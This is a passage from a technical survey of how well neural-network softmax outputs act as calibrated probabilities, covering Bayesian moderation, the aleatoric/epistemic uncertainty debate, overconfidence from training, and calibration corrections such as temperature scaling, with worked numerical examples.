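Denker and LeCun then combined the two ideas by drawing each calibration image as a blur the size of its error bar and blurring the new image in the same way. After what they called "ruthless approximations", the formula reduced to a version of softmax in which the factor multiplying the outputs could differ between classes and came mostly from measurable properties of the data. The exception was β, which they admitted was harder to measure. The paper makes a good case that ordinary outputs leave something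 out, but it doesn't test the probabilities against observed frequencies, so it doesn't show how much their method helps.

### MacKay's moderated outputs

In *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, David MacKay (1992) argued that a classifier should output class probabilities averaged over the possible values of the weights, and he proposed a simple approximation to the integral this requires.

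Suppose a two-class network's fitted weights give a logit a, and the plausible weights spread the logit around a in a Gaussian with variance s². The average output is then approximately

sigmoid(a / √(1 + πs²/8))

The variance depends on the slope of the logit with respect to each weight and on the curvature of the loss, as do Denker and LeCun's error bars.

The formula relies on the sigmoid closely resembling the cumulative Gaussian, Φ. Φ(λx) has the same slope as the sigmoid at zero when λ² = π/8. If the logit x has a Gaussian distribution with mean a and variance s², the average of Φ(λx) is exactly Φ(λa / √(1 + λ²s²)). Converting this back to a sigmoid gives the approximation.

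For a = 4 and s² = 16, the plug-in output is sigmoid(4) = 0.982. Dividing the logit by the square root, 2.70, reduces it to 1.48 and the output to 0.815. Numerical integration gives 0.819, so the approximation is off by only about 0.004 here.

Confidence falls because the sigmoid flattens out. Two equally plausible networks with logits of 0 and 8 also have a mean logit of 4 and a variance of 16. Their outputs are 0.5 and 0.9997, which average 0.75. The output at the mean logit is 0.982, and the higher logit gives an output only slightly above that, while the lower logit gives one far below it. MacKay called this effect "moderation".

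Moderation matters most where the data constrain the logit least. For example, if a classifier has a single weight with a fitted value of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the fitted logit for input x is x and its variance is x².

| Input x | Plug-in output | Moderated output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.815 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |

As x grows, the plug-in output approaches 1, but the moderated output never exceeds about 0.83. There is a real chance that the weight is negative, which would make a large x evidence for the other class, and increasing x does not reduce that chance.

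MacKay demonstrated the approximation and reported that moderated outputs performed better than those of the most probable network. For two classes, the improvement must have come from better probabilities rather than better choices of class, because moderation divides the logit by a positive number, which never moves the output across 0.5.

The paper also successfully used a quantity called the evidence to choose the strength of weight decay and to rank networks with different numbers of hidden units. The evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the training data, averaged over its prior. In the coin example, a model in which the coin is certainly fair gives three heads in a row a probability of 1/8, and a model with a uniform prior on h gives 1/4, so three heads favour the flexible model by two to one. For the sequence heads, tails, heads, tails, the probabilities are 1/16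 and 1/30, which favour the fair-coin model. The flexible model can accommodate any sequence, but it has to divide its probability among all of them. Calculating the evidence requires no held-out examples, which leaves more data for training.

### Two predictions of 0.5

Averaging over weights still produces one probability per class, which can hide the important difference between randomness in the outcome and uncertainty about the weights. For example, the probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 both for a coin you know to be fair and for one you know nothing about, where a uniform prior on its chance of heads seems reasonable.

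The two coins are equivalent if you must place one bet on one toss. In their survey *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) concede that the source of uncertainty may be irrelevant to someone who has to decide now. *It's all in your head* (2026) goes further and argues that every such probability expresses a rational degree of belief, whether it stems from chance or ignorance. Someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should adopt that chance as their degree of belief.

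Predictions for the two coins differ when there is more than one toss. The probability of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/3 for the unknown one, because a first head is evidence that the unknown coin favours heads. After eight heads in ten tosses, the predicted probability of heads is still 0.5 for the fair coin but has risen to 0.75 for the unknown one. More data would therefore help only in predicting the unknown coin.

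Researchers call the fair coin's uncertainty aleatoric and the additional uncertainty about the other coin's bias epistemic. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's standard account, only epistemic uncertainty can be reduced. For a classifier, overlapping classes produce aleatoric uncertainty, and doubt about the right weights is epistemic. In Bishop's formula for predicting a continuous quantity, the variance is the sum of an aleatoric noise term, which remains however much data there is, and an epistemic term for uncertainty in the weights, which goes to zero as the amount of data goes to infinity.

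The usual way to measure the two in a classifier uses entropy:

total = entropy of the averaged prediction

aleatoric = average entropy of the individual networks' predictions

epistemic = total − aleatoric

The epistemic part is the mutual information between the weights and the label, which is how much we expect to learn about the weights by observing the label. It is large when individual networks make confident but different predictions.

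Both coins have a total uncertainty of log 2, or 0.693 nats. All of it is aleatoric for the fair coin, while for the unknown coin 0.5 nats is aleatoric and 0.193 is epistemic. A single fitted network always has zero epistemic uncertainty by this measure, because there are no other networks to compare its predictions with. Its softmax entropy doesn't show whether its uncertainty is purely aleatoric, like the fair coin's, or partly epistemic, like the unknown coin's.

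### The criticism of softmax confidence

*Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) addresses this gap in a much-quoted complaint that people often misread softmax outputs as "model confidence". It includes a sketch of a two-class problem whose training data lie within a limited range. The fitted logit keeps climbing outside that range, so a point far away gets a probability of 1. Passing the whole spread of plausible logits through the sigmoid instead gives a lower probability, which is the effect MacKay called moderation. The sketch explains the argument but does not measure how often real networks behave this way.

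Gal and Ghahramani found a way to do this averaging with little computation. Their method uses dropout, a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each step. Engineers normally turn dropout off when the network is in use, but Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran each input through the network many times, and averaged the results. They showed that training with dropout approximately fits a distribution over weights to the posterior of a known probabilistic model, so each pass amounts to drawing one plausible network.

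In one test they fitted about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and predicted values well beyond the last one. The ordinary network gave an absurd value with no warning. With dropout left on, the averaged prediction was still absurd, but its wide error band showed that it deserved little trust.

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, criticized the loss as well as the output. They wrote that cross-entropy training is "mere Maximum Likelihood Estimation" and yields a point estimate of the class probabilities with no measure of how uncertain that estimate is. They gradually rotated a handwritten 1 and fed it to LeNet, a standard digit-reading network. LeNet misclassified the image with high softmax confidence, as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between about 110 and 130 degrees.

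They also blamed the exponentials in softmax for inflating the top probability. This part of the criticism is weak, because training sets the size of the logits, and smaller logits give less extreme probabilities.

Sensoy and colleagues' own network outputs an amount of "evidence" eₖ for each class instead of a probability. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With K classes and S = Σₖ (eₖ + 1), the estimated probability of class k is (eₖ + 1)/S and the uncertainty is K/S. With ten classes and no evidence, each class has a probability of 0.1 and the uncertainty is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, S is 50, that class has a probability of 0.82, and the uncertainty is 0.2. The uncertainty distinguishes the two coins, since evidence of (0, 0) and evidence of (1000, 1000) both give a probability of 0.5 but have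 uncertainties of 1 and about 0.001. When the digit was rotated past about 50 degrees, this network's probabilities fell sharply and its uncertainty rose.

It is less clear that the evidence corresponds to anything. The training data contain one label per image and no record of how much evidence there should be. The simplest of the three losses that Sensoy and colleagues considered is −log((e_c + 1)/S) for the correct class c, which depends only on the estimated probability, so it can't distinguish the two coins at all. The loss they preferred is

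Σₖ [(yₖ − pₖ)² + pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1)]

where pₖ is the estimated probability and yₖ the label. If the probabilities stay fixed, the second term always falls as S rises, however few examples there were. This loss on its own therefore favours unlimited evidence, and a separate penalty on evidence for wrong classes has to hold it back. The uncertainty that results depends on the balance between these terms. A 2022 proof by Bengs and colleagues points the same way. As Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, summarises it, minimising a loss gives a network no incentive to report this second layer of uncertainty faithfully.

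### Plug-in outputs as predictions

A plug-in output is still a probability. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) defines a predictive model as whatever distribution a learning method produces from its training data. Bayesian averaging and ordinary deep learning are both such methods. Either kind of prediction can guide a decision, and a proper scoring rule can score both against outcomes.

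Averaging over networks does not guarantee a lower expected cross-entropy than using one fitted network. Suppose a group of inputs has a plug-in output of 0.98 from the single network and a moderated output of 0.82 from the average. Which output has the lower expected cross-entropy depends on how often the predicted class is correct.

| Predicted class correct | Loss with 0.98 | Loss with 0.82 |
|---|---|---|
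| 98% of the time | 0.098 | 0.229 |
| 82% of the time | 0.721 | 0.471 |

If the network is right 98% of the time, moderation has made good probabilities worse. The penalty is 0.131 nats for unneeded caution and 0.249 for overconfidence, so someone with no labelled cases to check has some reason to moderate. But one needs labels to tell which row applies. Bickford Smith and colleagues likewise insist on checking predictions against external data, because uncertainty computed from a model is not a reliable guide to whether to trust it.

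The Bayesian average also depends on the prior. After three heads in three tosses, the uniform prior gives a probability of 0.8 for heads on the next toss. The Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on extreme biases, gives 0.875. A prior equivalent to the uniform one plus 49 earlier heads and 49 earlier tails gives 0.515. People can argue about which prior is sensible for a coin, but few have any opinion about a single weight in an image classifier. Bishop chose a Gaussian prior for its simplicity, noting that we generally have little idea beforehand what the weights should be.

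No one can compute the integral exactly for a large network, so the answer also depends on the approximation. MacKay's method uses a Gaussian around one peak and ignores the others. In Gal and Ghahramani's carbon dioxide test, changing the units' activation function changed the error band so much that they drew it at eight standard deviations for one network and two for another. Many engineers instead train several networks from different random starting weights and use their disagreement as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young analysed a setting in which these networks fit the training data exactly and found that the variance between them was proportional to the square of the scale of the starting weights. Doubling that scale, which the engineer chooses, therefore quadruples the apparent uncertainty even if the data stay the same.

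Pearce and colleagues add that averaging methods have been too demanding and awkward for most users to adopt, while plain softmax confidence does capture some of the epistemic uncertainty about unfamiliar images. They defend its usefulness as a warning signal and state that this implies nothing about calibration.

### Disputes over the two kinds of uncertainty

The critics' case relies on a clean division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, which has also been criticized. One problem is that the division depends on what information is available. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss. Someone who had measured the coin's physical state exactly could predict how it would land better than chance, so uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric becomes epistemic. Similarly, the uncertainty in the 73%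 chance of illness given the blood measurement is irreducible only for a doctor who is limited to that one measurement.

The definitions also conflict. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) describes a belief split evenly between two opposite possibilities, such as a coin that has either two heads or two tails. Every toss is certain once you know which coin it is, so the entropy measure counts all 0.693 nats as epistemic, the maximum possible. Under another definition, epistemic uncertainty shrinks as fewer models remain plausible, and here only two remain. Someone who began with a uniform prior and then learned that the coin was one of these two has ruled out nearly every possibility, yet the entropy measure of their epistemic uncertainty has risen from 0.193 to 0.693 nats.

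Bickford Smith and colleagues trace such confusion to a scheme that has only two concepts, which researchers use to cover many more, including the randomness in the data, the model's accuracy and the effect of further training. They would start from the decision to be made and its loss function. The measure of uncertainty is then variance for squared error and entropy for log loss. The reducible part is the amount by which this uncertainty is expected to fall with unlimited new data, and it depends on the learning method and on how the data are collected. An ordinary network trained with cross-entropy has reducible uncertainty in this sense, even though its epistemic uncertainty under the entropy measure is always zero.

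On this view, the entropy measure only estimates the reducible part, and the estimate can be poor. After three heads in three tosses with a uniform prior, the predicted probability of heads is 0.8. This prediction has an entropy of 0.500 nats, of which the measure counts 0.084 as epistemic. Suppose the coin is fair. The prediction is then overconfident, even though it averages over the coin's possible biases. As more tosses come in, the prediction moves toward 0.5 and its entropy rises toward 0.693, an increase of 0.193 nats where the measure implied a decrease of 0.084.

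The measure is still useful for choosing which examples to label next, a problem MacKay also addressed in 1992. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' comparison, it selected better training examples than total entropy did, although it estimated the long-run fall less accurately. They suggest that it tracks what can be learned about the weights from the next few labels, which is what matters when choosing examples.

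Young's paper supports the same doubts with a proof. Suppose inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where the label is a fair coin flip. At input 1 the label is always the same, but a hidden coin flip determined which label it is. The training data contain no information about the hidden flip, so the posterior predictive probability at input 1 stays at 0.5 however many such examples there are. The entropy measure counts all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but none of it is epistemic if the word means reducible by more training data. The two definitions cannot both be right, and Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. The uncertainty at input 1 belongs to the third category, because a single label there would remove it.

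The coin's plug-in and Bayesian predictions converge as tosses accumulate, but the network's predictions at input 1 may not. A fitted network may output 0.5, 0.9 or 0.01 there, depending on its starting weights and how it extrapolates, and a million more examples at input 0 need not bring that output closer to the Bayesian 0.5.

The argument was still open in late 2026. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) derives the competing measures from a common framework. It also cites other work from that year that defends the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and attributes the problems to the current mathematics. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reviews evidence that the two estimates rise and fall together in practice, and that the epistemic estimate can shrink as networks get larger even when the gaps in their training data remain.

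## Assumptions about the fit: enough data, a flexible model and the right minimum

The theorem assumes that the loss is averaged over the whole population, that the network can produce the class posterior, and that training finds the minimum of that loss. When one of these assumptions fails, the network can still choose the right class almost every time.

### Two training examples

Engineers don't have the population, so they minimise the loss on a training set instead. Two examples are enough to show how far apart the two minima can be. Suppose one has x = −1 and belongs to class 0, and the other has x = +1 and belongs to class 1. The network has a single weight w and outputs sigmoid(wx) as the probability of class 1. Both examples then have the same loss, and the total is

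L(w) = 2 log(1 + exp(−w))

The loss is 0.627 at w = 1 and 0.013 at w = 5. It keeps falling as w increases, so no finite w minimises it. Training therefore pushes the output towards 1 at x = +1 and towards 0 at x = −1.

That would be correct if the class always matched the sign of x. But suppose that in the population, 70% of cases with x = +1 and 30% of cases with x = −1 belong to class 1. The correct outputs are then 0.7 and 0.3, which require w = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. A sample with one case at each input still has a 49% chance of containing the two labels above.

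| Weight w | Output at x = +1 | Loss on the two training cases | Expected loss on two new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.847 | 0.700 | 0.713 | 1.222 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.627 | 1.227 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.013 | 3.013 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.0001 | 6.000 |

Beyond w = 0.847, the training loss keeps falling while the expected loss on new cases rises. The other possible samples of this size don't lead to 0.7 either. There is a 9% chance that both labels are reversed, which sends w towards minus infinity, and a 42% chance that the two labels are the same, in which case the training loss is lowest at w = 0 and the model outputs 0.5 for every input.

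More cases at the same two inputs would solve the problem. With ten cases at each, the chance that all 20 labels match the sign of x is 0.0008. But photographs and recordings almost never repeat exactly. If each input occurs once, its observed class makes up 100% of the training cases at that input, and a network flexible enough to fit every label can always lower its loss by becoming more confident in those labels.

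### Gradient descent on separable data

A training set is linearly separable if some weighted sum of the inputs puts every example on the correct side of zero. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) showed that logistic regression has no finite best weights on such data. Adding a small multiple of any separating weights to the current weights raises every example's logit in favour of its own class, which lowers every example's loss. The loss can therefore be lowered from any finite weights.

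They also worked out what gradient descent, the usual step-by-step training method, does in this case. After t steps the weights have grown roughly in proportion to log t, and the training loss has shrunk in proportion to 1/t. In the two-point example, with w starting at zero and very small steps, the weight follows

w + exp(w) = 2t + 1

where t is now the number of steps times their size. It reaches 5 at t = 76 but 10 only at about t = 11,000. In practice training always stops somewhere, so the confidence is finite, but it depends on when the engineer stopped.

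While the weights grow, their direction slowly approaches that of the separator with the widest margin between the classes. This can improve accuracy on new cases long after the network has fitted every training label. But if the final direction misclassifies even one validation example (a labelled example kept out of training), the loss on that example grows with the weights, and the validation loss eventually rises in proportion to log t.

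Soudry and colleagues proved this for weighted sums and some restricted deep networks. They also saw the same pattern in an ordinary image network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Passes through the data | Training error | Validation error | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4% | 12.4% | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 11.1% | 0.77 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 8.92% | 1.01 |
| 4,000 | 0% | 8.9% | 1.18 |

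Soudry and colleagues concluded that engineers should use the validation error rather than the validation loss to decide when to stop training, because the rising loss only reflects larger weights and the model may still be improving. This is good advice for someone who needs only the predicted class, but the rising loss means that the predicted probabilities are getting worse. A network that always gave the correct class a probability of 0.59 would have a loss of 0.52, and one that always gave it 0.31 would have a loss of 1.18.

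### Stopping early

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, analysed the case that matters most here, in which the population is noisy but the training set is still separable. This happens when a model has at least as many effective parameters as training examples. They proved that gradient descent stopped at the right time gives outputs that approach the class posterior as the training set grows. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the expected loss on new examples is infinite, and the outputs stay a fixed distance from the true probabilities on average.

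Stopping training early can also help accuracy. For a broad class of these problems, the number of examples needed for near-optimal accuracy grows only polynomially if training stops early, but at least exponentially for any method that fits every training label. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 results because the labels in Wu and colleagues' problems are very noisy, and a network that fits them all must fit the noise too.

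The proof assumes that the true log odds are a weighted sum of Gaussian inputs. The right stopping time depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so Wu and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee for optimally tuned stopping, not a practical algorithm. An engineer would have to estimate the stopping time from held-out cases, most naturally by watching the validation loss, which Soudry and colleagues advised against using.

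A penalty on large weights works in a similar way. Adding 0.354w² to the loss in the two-point example puts the minimum at w = 0.847, but choosing 0.354 requires already knowing the 0.7. Averaging over plausible weights also lowers the confidence, by an amount that depends on the prior.

### Models that cannot match the posterior

Unlimited data would remove all these difficulties, but training still could not reach the class posterior if no setting of the weights produces it. White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, showed that under general conditions the maximum-likelihood estimate still converges as the data grow, to the member of the model family with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution. This agrees with the earlier split of a classifier's expected loss into entropy and divergence. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing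 a later book by White, describes this weaker goal as "convergence to the best approximation to the truth".

The best approximation can still give misleading probabilities. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one input and two equally common classes. Inputs from class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, and inputs from class 1 evenly between −1 and 3. The posterior probability of class 1 is therefore 0 below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression must approximate these two steps with one smooth curve. With unlimited data, the best fit has a weight of about 1.45 and a constant term of zero.

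| Input x | True probability of class 1 | Fitted output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.95 |

The prediction is right half the time when the output is 0.79 and every time when it is 0.83. The expected loss is 0.424 nats per case, compared with 0.347 for the true posterior, and more data will not eliminate this difference.

A weight of zero, which the model family also allows, would give 0.5 for every input. This output is accurate as a frequency, because exactly half of all cases belong to class 1. But its expected loss is 0.693, so training moves away from it to outputs that are more informative but match the actual frequencies less closely.

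A network with enough hidden units could follow the two steps closely. But this flexibility also helps it separate a noisy training set, which can make its outputs overconfident. An engineer who enlarges a network to satisfy this premise therefore needs more data or some restraint on the weights to prevent overconfidence.

### Calibration and expected calibration error

Nobody knows the class posterior for a real photograph, so researchers usually test something weaker. A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right:

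P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p for every p

For instance, 80% of predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A stronger version applies the same test to the probabilities of all the classes, not only the largest.

Few predictions have exactly the same confidence, so researchers group them into confidence ranges, called bins, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here is an invented example with 1,000 predictions.

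| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.004 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.050 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.078, or 7.8%. ECE ignores the direction of each bin's gap, so an overconfident bin can't cancel an underconfident one. Errors within a bin can cancel, though, so ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. For example, if half the predictions in a bin have a confidence of 0.85 and are right 95% of the time, and the other half have a confidence of 0.95 and are right 85% of the time, the bin has no gap.

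A perfectly calibrated forecast can still differ from the class posterior. Suppose 30% of the patients who come to a clinic have appendicitis. Given their measurements, a quarter of the patients have a true risk of 0.9 and the rest have a true risk of 0.1. A forecaster who says 0.3 for every patient is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the patients given that number have the illness. A forecaster who gives each patient their true risk is also perfectly calibrated, but only this second forecaster helps a surgeon decide which patients to operate on.

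Proper scoring rules do distinguish the two forecasters. The average cross-entropy loss is 0.611 nats for the first and 0.325 for the second. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) divides the expected loss into calibration error and refinement error, which measures how poorly the outputs distinguish one case from another. The first forecaster has zero calibration error and the largest possible refinement error. Adjusting the outputs afterwards cannot reduce refinement error, because no function can turn a constant 0.3 into 0.9 for the right cases and 0.1 for the others.

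### Training that stops short of the minimum

The third premise is that training reaches the global minimum. Nobody can check this for a large network, but Błasiok and colleagues found that a weaker condition is enough for calibration. A classifier is perfectly calibrated if no function applied to its final outputs, such as one that changes every 0.9 to 0.8, would lower the expected loss. This is true however far the loss is from the global minimum.

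The proof uses the defining property of a proper scoring rule. If cases with an output of 0.9 belonged to class 1 only 80% of the time, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 would lower the expected loss. If every output already matches the frequency of class 1 among the cases that receive it, no such replacement can lower the loss.

Real networks won't meet this condition exactly. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only smooth adjustments, and define the "post-processing gap" as the largest reduction in expected loss that such an adjustment can achieve. They measure calibration with smooth calibration error, which uses smooth functions in place of bins. For squared error they proved that

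(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × (smooth calibration error)

If the gap is 0.0001, for example, the calibration error is at most 0.01. A similar result holds for cross-entropy, with adjustments that move each logit by at most 4. The two-point network with w = 5 has a large gap, since moving its logits from 5 and −5 to 1 and −1 lowers the expected loss per case from 1.507 to 0.613.

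Deep networks may pass this test because a few extra layers can adjust the output smoothly. Suppose training minimised the expected squared error plus a penalty of λ for each unit of complexity, and an adjustment added at most one unit. Any adjustment that lowered the error by more than λ would also lower this total, which training had already minimised, so the final network's post-processing gap is at most λ. Logistic regression cannot generally build in such adjustments, since its logit must be a linear function of its inputs. In the example with two steps, a simple adjustment of its outputs would lower the loss.

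The condition does not guarantee that the outputs are close to the class posterior. The forecaster who always says 0.3 meets it, because no adjustment of a constant would lower the expected loss. The condition also concerns the expected loss over the population, and a network that cannot be improved on its training set can still be easy to improve on new cases. Błasiok and colleagues set that problem aside in their proofs. They call their suggestion that ordinary training finds the useful adjustments by itself "informal and speculative". Whether a particular network is calibrated still has to be measured.

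### The measurements of 2017

Researchers found in 2005 that the small networks of the time were usually well calibrated on yes/no tasks. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) has the best-known measurements of later networks. It compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its ECE was 16.53%, against 4.85% for LeNet.

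They then varied one feature of the networks at a time. ECE rose as networks became deeper or wider. It was also higher with less weight decay and with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to speed up training. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim these features were the causes. The explanation they offered, which fits the two-point example, is that once a large network classifies almost every training example correctly, it can lower the training loss further only by raising its confidence.

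The course of training supports this explanation. In one run on CIFAR-100, Guo and colleagues reduced the step size, and the test log-loss then began to worsen while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. They concluded that the network had learned to classify better "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities". A simplified two-class calculation shows how loss can rise while error falls. A network that is right 71% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.71 has a loss of 0.602 nats. If its accuracy rises to 73% but its confidence rises to 0.95, the loss rises to 0.846 nats.

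### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single adjustable number, the temperature T. T is chosen to minimise the log-loss on held-out examples, and the method does not change the network's weights or its choice of class. They tested it on six image datasets and four text datasets, with results such as these.

| Data | Network | ECE before | ECE after |
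|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 photographs | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | DenseNet, 161 layers | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| News articles, 20 topics | Deep averaging network | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | TreeLSTM | 6.63% | 1.84% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Deep averaging network | 0.85% | 0.91% |

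Most of the error in the image networks therefore came from the scale of their logits, which were too large overall but in fairly sensible ratios to one another. One would expect this if training had continued to enlarge the weights after fitting the labels. In the two-point example, given enough held-out cases, a temperature of 5.9 would bring the weight of 5 back to 0.847 and restore the correct output of 0.7.

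Temperature scaling cannot repair every kind of error. In the example with two steps, dividing the logit by T has the same effect as changing the weight. The weight is already at its best value, 1.45, so the best temperature is T = 1, which changes nothing. More flexible corrections can make calibration worse. Matrix scaling, which replaces the single temperature with a matrix of adjustable numbers, overfitted the 5,000 held-out CIFAR-100 images and raised the ResNet's ECE from 16.53% to 25.49%.

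Engineers can also keep the logits small during training, which avoids a separate correction afterwards. Joo and Chung tried this with a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. With ordinary weight decay, mild settings left the logits too large and strong ones shrank all the weights to zero. Penalising the logits directly worked better. One such penalty reduced ECE from 13.95% to 4.67% and raised accuracy from 74.6% to 76.2%. Another gave a higher ECE of 5.52% but a lower log-loss (1.07 against 1.15), so which network had the better probabilities depends on the measure used.

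### Image classifiers since 2017

The 2017 figures describe the networks of that time. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues at Google, 2021) tested 180 image models from 16 families and reported that some of the most accurate families were also among the best calibrated. These included the Vision Transformer, an image model built on an architecture originally designed for language. Within a family, larger models still tended to have a somewhat higher ECE, but the differences between families mattered more, and the old trend of calibration worsening as accuracy improved did not hold across families.

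The reason is unclear. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that recent networks learn from so much data that lowering the training loss is almost the same as lowering the expected loss. Minderer and colleagues provide some evidence against a simple version of this. They trained the same ResNet-based design on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images, then trained each version on ImageNet. The size of the first dataset had no consistent effect on calibration. For one model, ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%, respectively. They suspected architecture was a major factor. However, all three versions finished training on the same 1.3 million images, which may have evened out the differences.

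By 2025 some leading models were underconfident rather than overconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared six architectures on ImageNet and found this in the three newest, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 9.4%, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer, making the newer model slightly better calibrated than the older one.

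When Hekler and colleagues also tested the six architectures on four sets of medical images, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, regardless of generation. This is evidence against a general rule that transformers give better probabilities.

One plausible cause of underconfidence is label smoothing, which replaces the usual targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With four classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target for the correct class is 0.925 and the target for each of the others is 0.025. The best output for the correct class is then 0.925, even when the answer is certain. Targets of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the networks of the 1980s from outputting the posterior for the same reason.

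*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026) shows this pattern in networks trained with label smoothing to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and "no tumour". The fitted temperatures were all between 0.58 and 0.68, so the logits were too small. A temperature of 0.6 would raise the top output for logits of (2, 1, 0) from 0.665 to 0.817. Scaling reduced ECE in eight of nine runs, for example from 6.2% to 3.1% for a large Vision Transformer.

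Some recent image classifiers are not trained for the particular classes they choose between. Instead, a vision-language model can compare a photograph with the written names of the classes and apply softmax to the similarity scores. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measured the ECE of such a model on ten sets of images. It averaged 4.43% but ranged from 1.60% on a set of everyday objects to 9.12% on satellite images, so the average would be a poor guide to the error on any one kind of image.

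### Correcting outputs in 2026

Berta and colleagues ran the largest recent comparison of corrections. In each of nearly 2,000 experiments, they applied dozens of methods to one model's predictions on one dataset. They ranked the methods mainly by how much each reduced squared error, because some methods that sort outputs into bins lower ECE but make the predictions worse overall.

On image data, almost any correction was better than none. The uncorrected outputs beat fewer than 20% of the competing methods on average, while the best method for problems with more than two classes beat about 95%. That method, structured matrix scaling, has as many adjustable numbers as the matrix scaling that failed in 2017, but it penalises large adjustments, and the penalty depends on the number of classes and held-out examples. It also did better than temperature scaling, which is still the simplest correction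 but no longer the best available.

For older kinds of model on tables of data, such as medical or financial records, the gains were smaller. On yes/no tasks, no correction was consistently better than leaving the outputs alone. With more than two classes, structured matrix scaling again stood out, beating nearly 70% of the competing methods on average, while the uncorrected outputs beat fewer than half. Many of these models were not neural networks, so these results are limited evidence about softmax in particular. Only 41 of the experiments used images, and many of those reused predictions from networks of the 2010s. They are a good test of correction methods but don't show how well calibrated the networks of 2026 are in general. The benchmark also leaves out text, where Błasiok and colleagues cite reports of good calibration in some language models.

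All these corrections rely on labelled held-out cases that resemble the cases the network will later be used on. Hekler and colleagues fitted a temperature on clean photographs and applied it to heavily corrupted ones, and one of the newest models then had a higher ECE than it had without correction.

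## Assumptions about the data: same source, same classes, familiar inputs

In the theorem behind reading outputs as probabilities, the "true" probabilities are the label frequencies in the population that supplied the training data. A user can rely on them only if new inputs come from that population, one of the listed classes is always correct, and the labels mean what the user thinks they mean.

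### One agreed label per image

The theorem assumes that each label is a random draw from P(class | input). This assumption fits medical records, since patients with the same measurements can be ill or healthy. It fits photographs less well, because dataset builders usually give each image one agreed label. If 60% of viewers see a cat in a blurry photograph and 40% see a dog, the dataset records only "cat".

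A majority label is more predictable than one person's opinion. Suppose each viewer of the photograph independently has a 60% chance of choosing "cat". A panel of 51 viewers will then have a majority for "cat" about 93% of the time, so a network trained on majority labels should output about 0.93 for photographs like this one. That is the correct probability that the majority label is "cat", but it is far higher than the 60% chance that the next viewer will choose "cat".

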